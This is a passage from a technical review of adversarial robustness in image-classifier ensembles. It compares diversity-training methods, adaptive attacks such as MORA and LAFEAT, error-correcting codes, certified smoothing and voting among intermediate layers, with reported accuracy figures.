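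Now suppose that every member uses all the pixels with equal weight and the signs are random. At a given pixel, the four signs all agree with probability 1/8, split three to one with probability 1/2 and cancel out with probability 3/8. The average has $\tfrac18 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.375$ of a single member's L1 norm, so the ensemble flips at about $2.7m$.

| Gradients of the four members | Cosine between two members | Does an attack on one member transfer? | L∞ change that flips the average | L2 change, relative to one member |
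|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | Yes | $m$ | 1× |
| On separate pixels | 0 | No | $m$ | 2× |
| On all pixels, with random signs | About 0 | No | About $2.7m$ | About 2× |

Zero correlation determines the gain in robustness under an L2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, but not under the L∞ bound that most tests of ensembles use. In the dense case, the gain grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\pi M/2}$ for $M$ members. If a change of 1/255 flips one member's prediction, an ensemble would need about forty members with perfectly random signs to raise that threshold to 8/255.

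Real networks seem to gain less than these ideal ones. Fooling two linear members with perpendicular gradients would take an L2 change about 41% larger than fooling one, but the boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues measured imply an increase of at most about 20%. Their networks were small and were not trained to differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

### Three measures of diversity

Claims that an ensemble is "diverse" or "decorrelated" may refer to any of three measurements, which can come apart.

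*Disagreement* is the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. It can be measured without an attack and does not depend on whether either member is right. If three members label an attacked cat "dog", "truck" and "frog", every pair disagrees even though all three are wrong. Something like this happened in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, where networks often failed on the same image but evidently not in the same way. Untargeted attacks on one ImageNet network fooled another on 61% to 95% of images, but targeted attacks almost never made the second network predict the attacker's chosen class.

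*Transfer* is the share of successful attacks on one member that also fool another, counting only images that both members classify correctly when unaltered. It depends on the two members, the attack and the size of the attack.

*Gradient similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the members' loss gradients at an input:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2}$$

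It is cheap to compute but describes only the immediate neighbourhood of that input.

According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the usual reason for caring about gradients is the hypothesis that members with aligned gradients have losses that behave alike around an image, and so share more adversarial examples. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides some experimental support. It describes 16 pairs of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST. Training pushed the gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular ones.

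In large networks, by contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that untargeted attacks usually transferred between five ImageNet models even though the models' gradients were almost perpendicular. The models' decision boundaries around an example image lined up closely. The attacks changed the images by large amounts, so the gradient at the original image may have little to do with the gradient at the boundary.

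*Learning from Peers* (2025) sorts training methods that promote diversity into those that aim to spread out the members' outputs and those that aim to reduce transfer.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, worked out when low gradient similarity does limit transfer. They call a model *$\beta$-smooth* if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, measured in L2. If two models $F$ and $G$ are $\beta$-smooth and their gradients are never longer than $B$, the probability that a targeted attack of L2 size $\epsilon$ transfers is at most

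$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\dfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class on any unaltered image, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest gradient similarity at any input. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

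To make a model predict the chosen class, the attacker has to bring the loss for that class below the loss for the correct one. The loss for the correct class can rise by at most about $\epsilon B$, and the loss for the chosen class can fall by about $\epsilon B$ times the cosine between the attacker's direction and the model's gradient. When two gradients have a cosine of $S$, no direction has a cosine above $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ with both, so the attack must be less effective on at least one model. It can still succeed there if that model's loss for the correct class was already at least as high as the formula's denominator. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with such a high loss is at most the model's average loss divided by that denominator. The term $\beta\epsilon^2$ covers the curvature that this linear approximation ignores.

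This reasoning applies to whatever direction the attacker picks, including one that attacks both models at once, so it limits the overlap itself, which a measured transfer rate does not. But its conditions are hard to meet. $\overline{S}$ is a maximum over all inputs, so a low average similarity on test images does not show that $\overline{S}$ is low. A change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR image has an L2 length of about 1.74. If a much smaller change can already make one of the models confidently predict the chosen class, then at $\epsilon = 1.74$ the terms $\epsilon B$ and $\beta\epsilon^2$ are too large for the denominator to stay positive, and there is no bound. This is very likely the case for ordinary networks.

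Even where the bound applies, making the gradients perpendicular only reduces the factor in brackets from 2, its value for parallel gradients, to about 1.71, while halving the length of the gradients halves the whole term. Yang and colleagues also proved a lower limit on transfer, which rises with gradient similarity and becomes tighter as the models become smoother. They conclude that an ensemble needs both perpendicular gradients and smoothness, because two sharply curved models can have gradients that are perpendicular almost everywhere and still have boundaries that lie arbitrarily close together.

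Their experiment supports this. An ensemble trained only to have dissimilar gradients had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, at an L∞ bound of just 0.01 (about 2.5/255). Adding a smoothness penalty raised this to 50.5%. Smoothness can make each member more robust by itself, so some of that gain may not come from diversity. Yang and colleagues found that both penalties were important and that the smoothness penalty contributed slightly more.

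### Averaging two imperfect classifiers

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, study when two ensemble members make fewer errors than one. Their theorem concerns *ambiguous pairs*, which are two examples that lie very close together but belong to different classes. Defences such as adversarial training flatten the loss, and a classifier whose output changes slowly has difficulty separating such examples. Deng and Mu prove that, on these pairs, two networks combined have a lower expected error than a single network, whether their probabilities are combined by taking the average or the maximum.

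The proof covers multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) and assumes limits on the curvature of the loss and on a matrix built from weights and activation derivatives. It also requires each classifier to be "acceptable". With a probability of at least 42.5%, the classifier must classify one example of the pair correctly with a score of at least $0.5 + 1/J$ and misclassify the other with a score of at most $0.5 + 1/J$, where $J > 2$ is an adjustable constant. The classes not in contention must also have low scores. The 42.5% comes from solving a polynomial inequality in the proof.

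In other words, members have to make correct predictions with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence. Suppose there are only two classes and $J = 10$, which puts the threshold at 0.6. One member gives the correct class 0.7, and the other wrongly gives the rival class 0.55, leaving 0.45 for the correct one. The correct class averages 0.575, so the ensemble is right. But an attacker would aim for a more confident mistake. If the mistaken member gave the rival class 0.8, the correct class would average 0.45 and the ensemble would be wrong.

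The theorem averages over possible networks on a fixed set of examples, which are not chosen to defeat the particular pair of networks in use, so it is closer to the binomial calculation than to a guarantee against a white-box attack. It also does not cover the convolutional networks used in most image tests, or members that share layers. Deng and Mu write that all the members are weak in some regions of the input space, however much training encourages diversity. They locate these regions approximately by attacking the whole ensemble, then train the members on the resulting images, preferentially assigning each image to a member that already handles it relatively well.

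## Ensembles of independently trained models under attack

Combining several weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Feature squeezing compares a network's prediction for an image with its predictions for a blurred copy and a copy with fewer colours, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Specialists+1 combines one general classifier with specialists for groups of classes that networks often confuse, and rejects an image if their joint confidence is low. The third combination ran three existing detectors of adversarial examples together. The researchers attacked each combination as a whole, with full knowledge of its parts, and every time they found adversarial examples that differed little from the original images. The designers of the first two combinations had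 chosen parts that should complement each other, so careless selection does not explain the result.

Later researchers tried to make the members of an ensemble fail differently by changing how they train.

### Four ways to train members to differ

ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS are four such methods. Their members have separate weights, but each member's training depends on the others, so the members are not strictly independent, as those of a deep ensemble are.

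ADP (*adaptive diversity promoting*), by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), acts on the members' outputs. It adds this term to the usual loss:

$$-\alpha\, H(\bar p)\;-\;\beta\,\log\det\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big)$$

Each column of $\tilde M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are perpendicular and 0 if two of them are identical. $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rewards the ensemble for leaving some probability to the wrong classes. Suppose three members each give a photograph of a cat 90% for "cat". ADP favours predictions that put the remaining 10% on different classes, such as "dog" for one member, "truck" for another and "frog" for the third. This is meant to make an attack push the members towards different wrong classes. But the term depends only on the predictions for the training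 images, and does not directly limit how fast those predictions change when an attacker alters the image.

GAL (*gradient alignment loss*), by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), acts on the gradients. For every pair of members $a$ and $b$, it penalises the cosine between their loss gradients:

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x \ell_a, \nabla_x \ell_b)\big)$$

The exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs the most weight.

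DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), aims to reduce transfer directly. It takes two training images, $x_s$ and $x$, and looks for a small change to $x_s$ that makes one layer of member $i$ respond as if it were seeing $x$:

$$z = \arg\min_{z'} \big\|f_i(z') - f_i(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z'-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

To a person, $z$ still looks like $x_s$. The other members then train on $z$ with the label of $x_s$, so they learn not to rely on the features that misled member $i$. This is close to adversarial training, except that each member trains on images made to mislead the other members.

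TRS, whose theory of transfer links low gradient similarity and smoothness, uses a penalty for each. For two members $F$ and $G$, it adds

$$\lambda_a \big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\Big(\|\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

The second part looks for the point near each training image where the losses are steepest and flattens them there. Adversarial training also searches for a worst case, but it looks for the highest loss instead of the steepest.

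### What stronger attacks left of the claims

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame 13 published defences, including ADP, with attacks tailored to each. In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu tested ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS on the full CIFAR-10 test set with an attack designed for ensembles. They used the original teams' trained models for the first three and retrained TRS from its released code. Each ensemble averages the probabilities of its members, which are small ResNet-20 networks. Most of the tests used an L∞ bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

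| Method | Members | Clean accuracy | Reported, at 0.01 | AutoAttack, at 0.01 | MORA, at 0.01 | MORA, at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 2.3% |
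| TRS (retrained) | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| TRS (retrained) | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Almost nothing is left at 0.03. None of the ensembles reached 5% there, even when they averaged logits or took a vote.

At a bound of 0.01, ADP, which changes only the outputs, has almost no robustness left, whereas the eight-member DVERGE ensemble loses only four points from its reported figure. DVERGE also kept 17% at 0.02. Yu and colleagues attribute its robustness to its resemblance to adversarial training, and note that it takes about five times as much compute to train as ADP. More members clearly helped GAL and DVERGE at the small bound, but the comparison includes no ordinary ensemble of the same size, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the diversity training.

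The TRS figures are less certain than the others. The method's inventors reported 50.5% accuracy under PGD at this bound, but the retrained three-member ensemble reached only 14.0%. Differences between the attacks may explain part of the gap, and so may the retraining, since the new ensemble classified only 70% of unaltered images correctly.

### Why ordinary attacks overrate ensembles

Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the inflated scores. One is a form of gradient masking that comes from averaging probabilities.

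With two classes, let a member's *lead* $k$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class. The member gives the correct class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-k})$, whose derivative with respect to $k$ is $p(1-p)$. Suppose that three members have leads of 8, 8 and 0.5, and that their leads are about equally sensitive to the pixels. The derivative is 0.235 for the third member and only 0.0003 for each of the others, so the third contributes about 700 times as much to the ensemble's gradient as either of them. PGD follows that gradient and soon fools the third member. The ensemble's average probability for the correct class is still about 67%, so the attack now needs to lower the other two members' probabilities. But even when the third member gives the correct class only 1%, it contributes about 30 times as much to the gradient as either of the others, so the attack keeps working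 mainly against a member that is already wrong.

Voting is harder to attack with gradients, because the result doesn't change until a member changes its prediction. The attacker has to replace the vote with a smooth approximation.

The other reason is the diversity training. When members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel when summed, and the result may be a poor direction for attacking any member. An attack on the ensemble's loss can then fool most members and still leave the ensemble correct. An attack can also fool the ensemble while most members remain correct. With eight members, fooling three was often enough if the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough if it averaged logits.

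MORA (short for *model-reweighing attack*) corrects the weights. It gives member $m$, out of $M$ members with logits $z_m$, the weight

$$\lambda_m = \mathbf{1}[k_m > 0]\cdot \frac{1}{\tau M}\, s_{\hat y}\,(1 + s_y - s_{\hat y}), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z_m/\tau)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\hat y$ its strongest rival. The first factor is zero for members that are already wrong, so the attack leaves them alone. The temperature $\tau$ makes confident members look less confident. Yu and colleagues set it to 5 for averaged probabilities, which in the example above would make the third member count less than twice as much as each of the others, instead of 700 times. The attack mixes the weighted sum of the members' logits with the ensemble's own output, rescales both and runs a version of PGD on the result. The full version also tries each of the nine wrong classes as a target.

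MORA lowered the accuracy of the eight-member GAL ensemble ten points further than AutoAttack did, with less than a third as many iterations. An AutoAttack score can therefore be well above an ensemble's true robustness, even when the ensemble simply averages its members' outputs. Self-ensembles use more complicated combining rules, and their published scores also come from AutoAttack, so those scores may be too high as well.

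The tests also show that a rule is not necessarily safer because it forces the attacker to fool more members. Voting was usually the least robust of the three rules, even though an attacker must make about half the members wrong to change the vote. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble had 46% robust accuracy at 0.01 with voting, 56% with averaged probabilities and 60% with averaged logits.

### Error-correcting output codes

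Ensembles whose members learn different tasks have done better at about 8/255 without training on attacked images. In the first attempt, Verma and Swami (2019) built an ensemble with an error-correcting code and reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against strong attacks. According to Philippon and Gagné, the attacks in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks reduced this to less than 5% at the same bound. The ensemble passed its members' outputs through several numerically unstable functions that hid the gradient, so the attackers skipped these functions and attacked the outputs directly.

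The members of that ensemble came in groups of four with shared early layers. Philippon and Gagné gave every member its own network, which led to the 26.4% robust accuracy mentioned earlier. Their results for different amounts of sharing show a steady decline, on 2,000 test images:

| Members | All networks separate | Pairs share early layers | Groups of four share early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
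| 16 | 26.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 32 | 25.0% | 11.7% | 3.3% |

Clean accuracy moved slightly the other way with 16 members, from 85.8% with separate networks to 88.5% with groups of four.

Philippon and Gagné argue that separate networks do better because they learn more varied features, which makes it harder to fool many of them at once. The table supports this, although the smaller number of weights may also contribute. The tasks also become more alike as the code gets longer, since there are only 511 ways to split ten classes into two groups. In the code for 16 members, any two members must treat at least three classes differently, even after swapping the two labels of one member. For 32 members, the minimum is one class. Near-duplicate members are likely to make the same mistakes, which could be one reason doubling the number of members did not help.

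The 26.4% depends heavily on which point the attack returns. Standard PGD returns the last point it reaches, even if an earlier point fooled the ensemble and the last one does not. Under standard PGD, the ensemble of 16 separate networks scored 41.1%. When Philippon and Gagné kept the last point that fooled the ensemble instead, the score fell to 26.4%. Their attacks did not reweight the members as MORA does, so a better attack could lower it further. But ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks scored 0.0% in the same tests, which makes this the best evidence that diversity can produce some robustness at this bound without adversarial training.

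### Adversarial training of the members

Adversarial training makes a much larger difference. With three ResNet-20s and no adversarial training, ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS all had 0.0% accuracy under MORA at a bound of 0.03. *Learning from Peers* tested adversarially trained versions of the same four methods, also with three ResNet-20s, and found accuracies of 36.1%, 34.7%, 44.3% and 39.1% respectively under AutoAttack at 0.031. The attacks differ, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

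AutoAttack also seems to be more reliable for adversarially trained ensembles. When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that averaged probabilities, MORA's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Robust accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

The method that *Learning from Peers* proposes, *collaborative ensemble adversarial training*, reached 51.75% on CIFAR-10 and 27.72% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, the highest scores in its comparison. It attacks the whole ensemble to produce training images and updates each member separately. While one member, $a$, trains, the method compares the probabilities that the other two, $b$ and $c$, give the correct class of the attacked image $\tilde x$. If they disagree, the image is probably near the ensemble's decision boundary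 and member $a$ may cast the deciding vote. The method therefore increases a penalty on the difference between $a$'s outputs for the attacked and the unaltered image:

$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\big|f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)\big|^2$$

With $\mu = 5$, the first factor is 1 when $b$ and $c$ agree exactly, and about 33 when one gives the correct class 0.9 and the other 0.2. A similar term for unaltered images keeps clean accuracy up.

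Plain adversarial training provided nearly all of the robustness. Under PGD with 20 steps, the same three networks reached 56.4% accuracy with plain adversarial training and 59.3% with the full method. Weighting images by the disagreement between the other members accounts for less than one point of that gain. Most of the rest comes from the penalty on changes in a member's own output, which makes each member more stable but does not make the members differ.

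The plain version also beat every rival method in the comparison, the best of which scored 51.4% under the same attack. The comparison gives no sign that a diversity term adds much once the members train on attacked images. But it is not a controlled test of diversity training, since the rivals did not all use the same optimiser or attack the whole ensemble during training.

Adding a fourth member or mixing three network sizes raised the collaborative method's AutoAttack score only to about 53%. The experiments include no single adversarially trained ResNet-20 for comparison, so they do not show how much the ensemble gains over one member. The best single models on RobustBench score over 70%, but they use much more training data.

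Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training should attack the whole ensemble or each member separately. Collaborative training attacks the whole ensemble, because an attack on one member misses weaknesses that the members share. Philippon and Gagné found that ensembles with error-correcting codes do better when each member trains on attacks against itself. An attack on their ensemble of 16 has to fool only about four members, so the others would train on input changes that do not challenge them. Both approaches could be right, since the members of a collaborative ensemble all perform the same task, while the members of a coded ensemble perform different ones.

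### Certified ensembles

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certify ensembles with *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and returns the most common prediction. Suppose that the ensemble predicts the top class on at least a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies, and that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed prediction then cannot change unless the L2 size of the attacker's change exceeds

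$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58.

The guarantee covers every change within the radius, including any that a future attack may find. It applies to the majority prediction over noisy copies, not to the ensemble's prediction for one copy. Because $p_A$ is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the sample does not establish that $p_A$ exceeds one half, the ensemble abstains.

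Ensembles help here for the same reason they help with ordinary images. The certified radius depends on how often the ensemble is wrong under random noise that the attacker does not choose, so averaging out the members' separate mistakes increases $p_A$. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, a single smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 37% at an L2 radius of 0.5. An earlier smoothed ensemble had 46%, and the best version of CEAR, with five ResNet-110s, had 51%.

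This version trained all its members at the same noise level. Training them with varied noise levels, CEAR's own method for increasing diversity, reduced the result at this radius to between 45% and 49%, depending on how the ensemble combined its members. Varied noise levels helped at larger radii. With $\sigma = 1$ and a radius of 1.0, the best result with them was 20%, compared with 16% without them and 11% for a single network.

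The certificates can be compared with the L∞ results above because changes within the usual L∞ bound of 8/255 have an L2 size of at most about 1.74. At an L2 radius of 1.75, CEAR's best certified accuracy is 10%, compared with 3% for a single smoothed network. CEAR therefore provably withstands every attack within that L∞ bound on about 10% of images. However, the noise needed for such a large radius reduces the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images to about 47%.

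Sadig and colleagues also attacked the members one at a time at an L∞ bound of 0.03. They report that the attacks succeeded 46% of the time across CEAR's ensemble and 97% of the time for a single smoothed network. The first figure is a transfer rate and the second comes from a direct attack, so the difference is little evidence of how the ensemble would perform if the attacker targeted all its members together.

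### Vision encoders in multimodal models

Models that answer questions about images use a *vision encoder* to turn each image into a list of features for a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared different encoders in one such model, LLaVA. With the standard encoder, CLIP, the average caption score, which measures how closely captions match those written by people, fell from 100.3 to 1.1 under the strongest attack at 8/255. With an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of images and texts, it fell from 96.1 to 41.6.

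Malik and colleagues then kept each encoder fixed and trained the rest of the model on attacked images. With the robust encoder, this raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5. With CLIP, the score under attack stayed at about zero, and the score on unaltered images fell to 54.8. The later parts of the model evidently could not make up for features that an attacker can change freely.

Some multimodal models use several encoders and pass all their features to the language model without a vote among the encoders. An attacker might therefore need to corrupt only the most fragile encoder. If so, adding a robust encoder to a fragile one would give little protection.

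## Predictions from intermediate layers under attack

Philippon and Gagné's coded ensembles lost most of their robustness when groups of members shared early layers, and the members of a self-ensemble share far more layers. The case for self-ensembles therefore requires separate evidence that the layers of one network can fail separately. Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked for this evidence using a linear probe on every layer of a ResNet152. They asked whether, when an attack makes the network classify a photograph of a car as a tortoise, the middle layers respond as if to a shell and legs or still respond to wheels and doors.

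### Attacks on one layer at a time

In their first experiment, they attacked the network's final output on 128 images, using changes of up to 8/255 to push each image towards a particular wrong class. They then recorded every probe's prediction. On unaltered images, accuracy rose from layer to layer. On the attacked images, most probes were nearly as accurate as before, and only those on the last few layers failed. The average probability of the target class also stayed low until the very last layers.

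Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that disagreement between middle and late layers could indicate that someone has tampered with the image. They also suggest that a classifier could use the middle layers to recover the correct class, which is harder.

The second experiment attacked the probe on one chosen layer at a time, with 512 attacks, and measured the accuracy of all the other probes. The attacked layers included the first, the last and several in between. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked probe, and the other large drops were mostly at nearby layers. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late probes mostly correct, and attacks on middle or late layers had little effect outside their own part of the network. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late bands. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four points in the first experiment and two in the second,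 so the samples are large enough to show the broad pattern but not small differences between neighbouring layers.

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a layer-voting defence, points out that networks tend to amplify a small change as it passes from layer to layer. This makes the first result less surprising, because an attack on the final output only has to change that output, and its effect in the early layers may still be tiny.

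The second result is odder. A late probe can be right when the attack has completely fooled an early one, even though the late layers receive the image only through the early ones. This is probably because a probe uses so little of the information in its layer. A ten-class probe reduces the hundreds of thousands of numbers from an early block to ten weighted sums. The attacker only has to shift those ten sums, while the next block receives every number and may hardly depend on the combinations that the probe uses. If so, the layer still holds nearly everything the rest of the network needs to recognise the car, even when its probe is fooled.

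What do the two experiments establish about an ensemble? Each attack worked against one layer's prediction and ignored the rest, so both experiments are transfer tests, which say little about whether the layers' failure sets overlap. An attacker who wants every layer to fail would instead solve, for example,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{l} L\big(h_l(f_l(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Neither experiment included this search. They show that attacks on one layer transfer poorly to distant layers, but not whether a single change within the bound can fool all the layers together. Even testing attacks on each layer against every other layer would not settle that.

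Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested the whole ensemble on networks much like this one, but without the multi-resolution input. They fitted linear heads to every layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet152 and of a vision transformer (a different type of network), and attacked the combined prediction. When they averaged the layers' logits, robust accuracy fell to zero at around 3/255, the same as for the last layer alone. With CrossMax, some robust accuracy remained at 5/255, the largest size they mention for these models. The single-layer attacks had left most layers correct at 8/255, so low transfer between layers at that size evidently does not make the ensemble robust at that size. However, the attack on the averaged logits may not have fooled many layers, because one layer with an extreme logit can outweigh all the others.

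### Intermediate layers as a help to the attacker

Yu, Gao and Xu reported nearly the opposite pattern in *LAFEAT* (2021). They trained a small classifier on an intermediate layer, attacked it, and examined the effect on the rest of the network. In an ordinarily trained WideResNet, attacking the classifier on the 17th convolution layer disrupted features throughout the network and made the final prediction wrong. The differences between the features of the original and attacked images grew with depth.

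In tests on seven published defences whose developers had reported high accuracy under PGD attacks, adversarial perturbations designed against a single intermediate block often fooled the final output too, even when the block was several blocks before the output.

A difference in the probes may explain why these attacks spread while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's stayed local. Yu and colleagues average each feature map to a single number before their linear layer. On a block with 256 feature maps, this gives a ten-class classifier 2,560 weights, compared with about 8 million for a probe that takes every activation separately. An attacker can fool the large probe with millions of small, scattered adjustments that the next layers may ignore. To fool the small probe, the attacker has to change the average strength of whole feature maps, and later layers are much more likely to respond to that.

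Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. Yu and colleagues' networks had learned all their weights for the CIFAR task, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan kept the ImageNet weights fixed and trained only the probes. Seven of the networks were defended, and the architectures differ. No experiment has separated these explanations. But if the probe matters, layer decorrelation depends partly on how the layers are read, and the separation that Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured might shrink with a different probe.

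LAFEAT turns intermediate layers into a tool for attacking ordinary networks. The attacker freezes the network, trains a small classifier on each block, and picks the block that helps most. Let $z_o$ be the logits of the final output, $z_l$ the logits of the classifier on block $l$, and $\sigma$ the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival in each. The attack raises the cross-entropy loss of the mixture

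$$z = w\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + (1-w)\,\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}$$

Dividing by the lead stops a very confident prediction from flattening the gradient. The attacker tries several values of $w$, but sets $w$ to 1 once block $l$ predicts wrongly, so that the attack targets only the output.

In most of the networks, the second-to-last block was the best, which fits the idea that layers near the output fail when the output does. The exceptions included one defence whose weakest block was the sixth from the end.

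Yu and colleagues used LAFEAT to attack 20 published CIFAR-10 defences, all but a few of them at 8/255, and found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack in every case. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points and was under 0.2 for 11 of the 20. A version that needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, also did better every time. Some defences had far lower accuracy than their inventors reported, in one case 0.21% instead of 77.68%, but AutoAttack had already reduced that one to 1.35%. The small gaps between LAFEAT and AutoAttack are therefore a fairer measure of what LAFEAT adds than the drops from the reported figures. Part of these gaps comes from LAFEAT's other components, such as its schedule of step sizes, but the intermediate layers always made the largest difference when Yu and colleagues added the components in different orders.

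They also tried using the inner classifiers for defence. They trained one WideResNet with standard adversarial training, and another in which they also adversarially trained classifiers on the inner blocks. Under the attack that used inner layers, accuracy was 41.05% for the first and 41.26% for the second, a difference well within sampling error. Clean accuracy improved more, from 79.6% to 83.5%.

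All of these targets make their prediction from the final output, so LAFEAT does not directly test how well a vote among layers would resist attack. It does show that intermediate predictions provide gradients an attacker can use. A self-ensemble already has a trained classifier on every layer, so an attacker with white-box access does not need to train them.

### The cost of less accurate layers

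The layers furthest from the output best resist an attack on it, but they are also the worst at classifying ordinary images. The designer of a defence therefore has to choose how much weight to give them.

Suppose that nine probes take a majority vote, three from each of the early, middle and late bands of layers. If all nine classify an unaltered image correctly, the attacker has to fool five, in at least two bands. If the three early probes were already wrong, fooling two more can be enough, and both can be in the same band, though the attacker may need more if the wrong probes choose different classes. The early layers therefore add no protection on images they misclassify, however hard those layers are to attack.

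A self-ensemble need not lose much accuracy on unaltered images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ResNet152 classified 89.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by itself and 87.1% as a self-ensemble. On CIFAR-100 it scored 65.7% both ways. Their combining rule allows for weak layers. Two other defences dealt with the problem by leaving out most layers.

### REGroup and voting by rank

Tiwari and colleagues use the top five layers of an ImageNet network, without retraining it, to rank all 1,000 classes. They chose these five because each could correctly classify at least 75% of a set of images that the network got right. Lowering this threshold to about 50% admitted earlier layers and considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

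Each layer votes twice. Most layers of these networks set negative values to zero before passing them on, and Tiwari and colleagues found that the discarded values also help to identify the class. For each feature map $i$ they add up the positive values and, separately, the sizes of the negative ones, then rescale each list to sum to 1. This gives two profiles of the image per layer. A class's profile, $C_y$, is a weighted average over 50 training images of that class. If $P$ is the profile of a new image, its distance from class $y$ is

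$$D(y) = \sum_i C_{y,i}\,\log\frac{C_{y,i}}{P_i}$$

Sorting the classes by this distance gives a ranking, and a *Borda count* combines the ten rankings. With 1,000 classes, a class gets 999 points for each first place, 998 for each second place, and so on, and the class with the highest total wins.

The main tests used attacked images that had already fooled the network's ordinary output, so the undefended network scores 0% on them.

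| Attack on the ordinary output | REGroup on ResNet-50 | REGroup on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None (images that the network classifies correctly) | 88% | 76% |
| PGD, L∞ bound of 4 steps | 48% | 46% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, L2 bound | 40% | 38% |
| PGD of any size, at least 90% confidence in the wrong class | 21% | 19% |
| SPSA, which uses no gradients from the network | 71% | 58% |
| Boundary attack, which also needs no gradients | 50% | 50% |

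So the upper layers often still predict the correct class when the output is wrong. But all these attacks targeted the ordinary output, not the vote, so they are transfer tests, like the single-layer attacks on the ResNet152. The row for high-confidence attacks is a reason for caution, because accuracy more than halves when the attacker pushes the output further into the wrong class, still without considering the other layers.

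Tiwari and colleagues' gradient-free attacks do not show whether REGroup masks gradients, because the attacks were not designed to change the outcome of its Borda count. The paper presents them as evidence against masking, but testing for it would require a gradient-free attack on the Borda count.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, REGroup lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 66%. Under PGD with a bound of 16 steps, it scored 22%. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 with denoising layers had the same clean accuracy and scored 49% under attack, according to its inventors. These results come from different networks and attacks, but the comparison is hardly unfair to REGroup, because its 22% comes from an attack that targeted the undefended network rather than REGroup itself. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell less, from 92% to 88%, and REGroup correctly classified 57% of the images on which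 PGD had fooled the network at a bound of 4.

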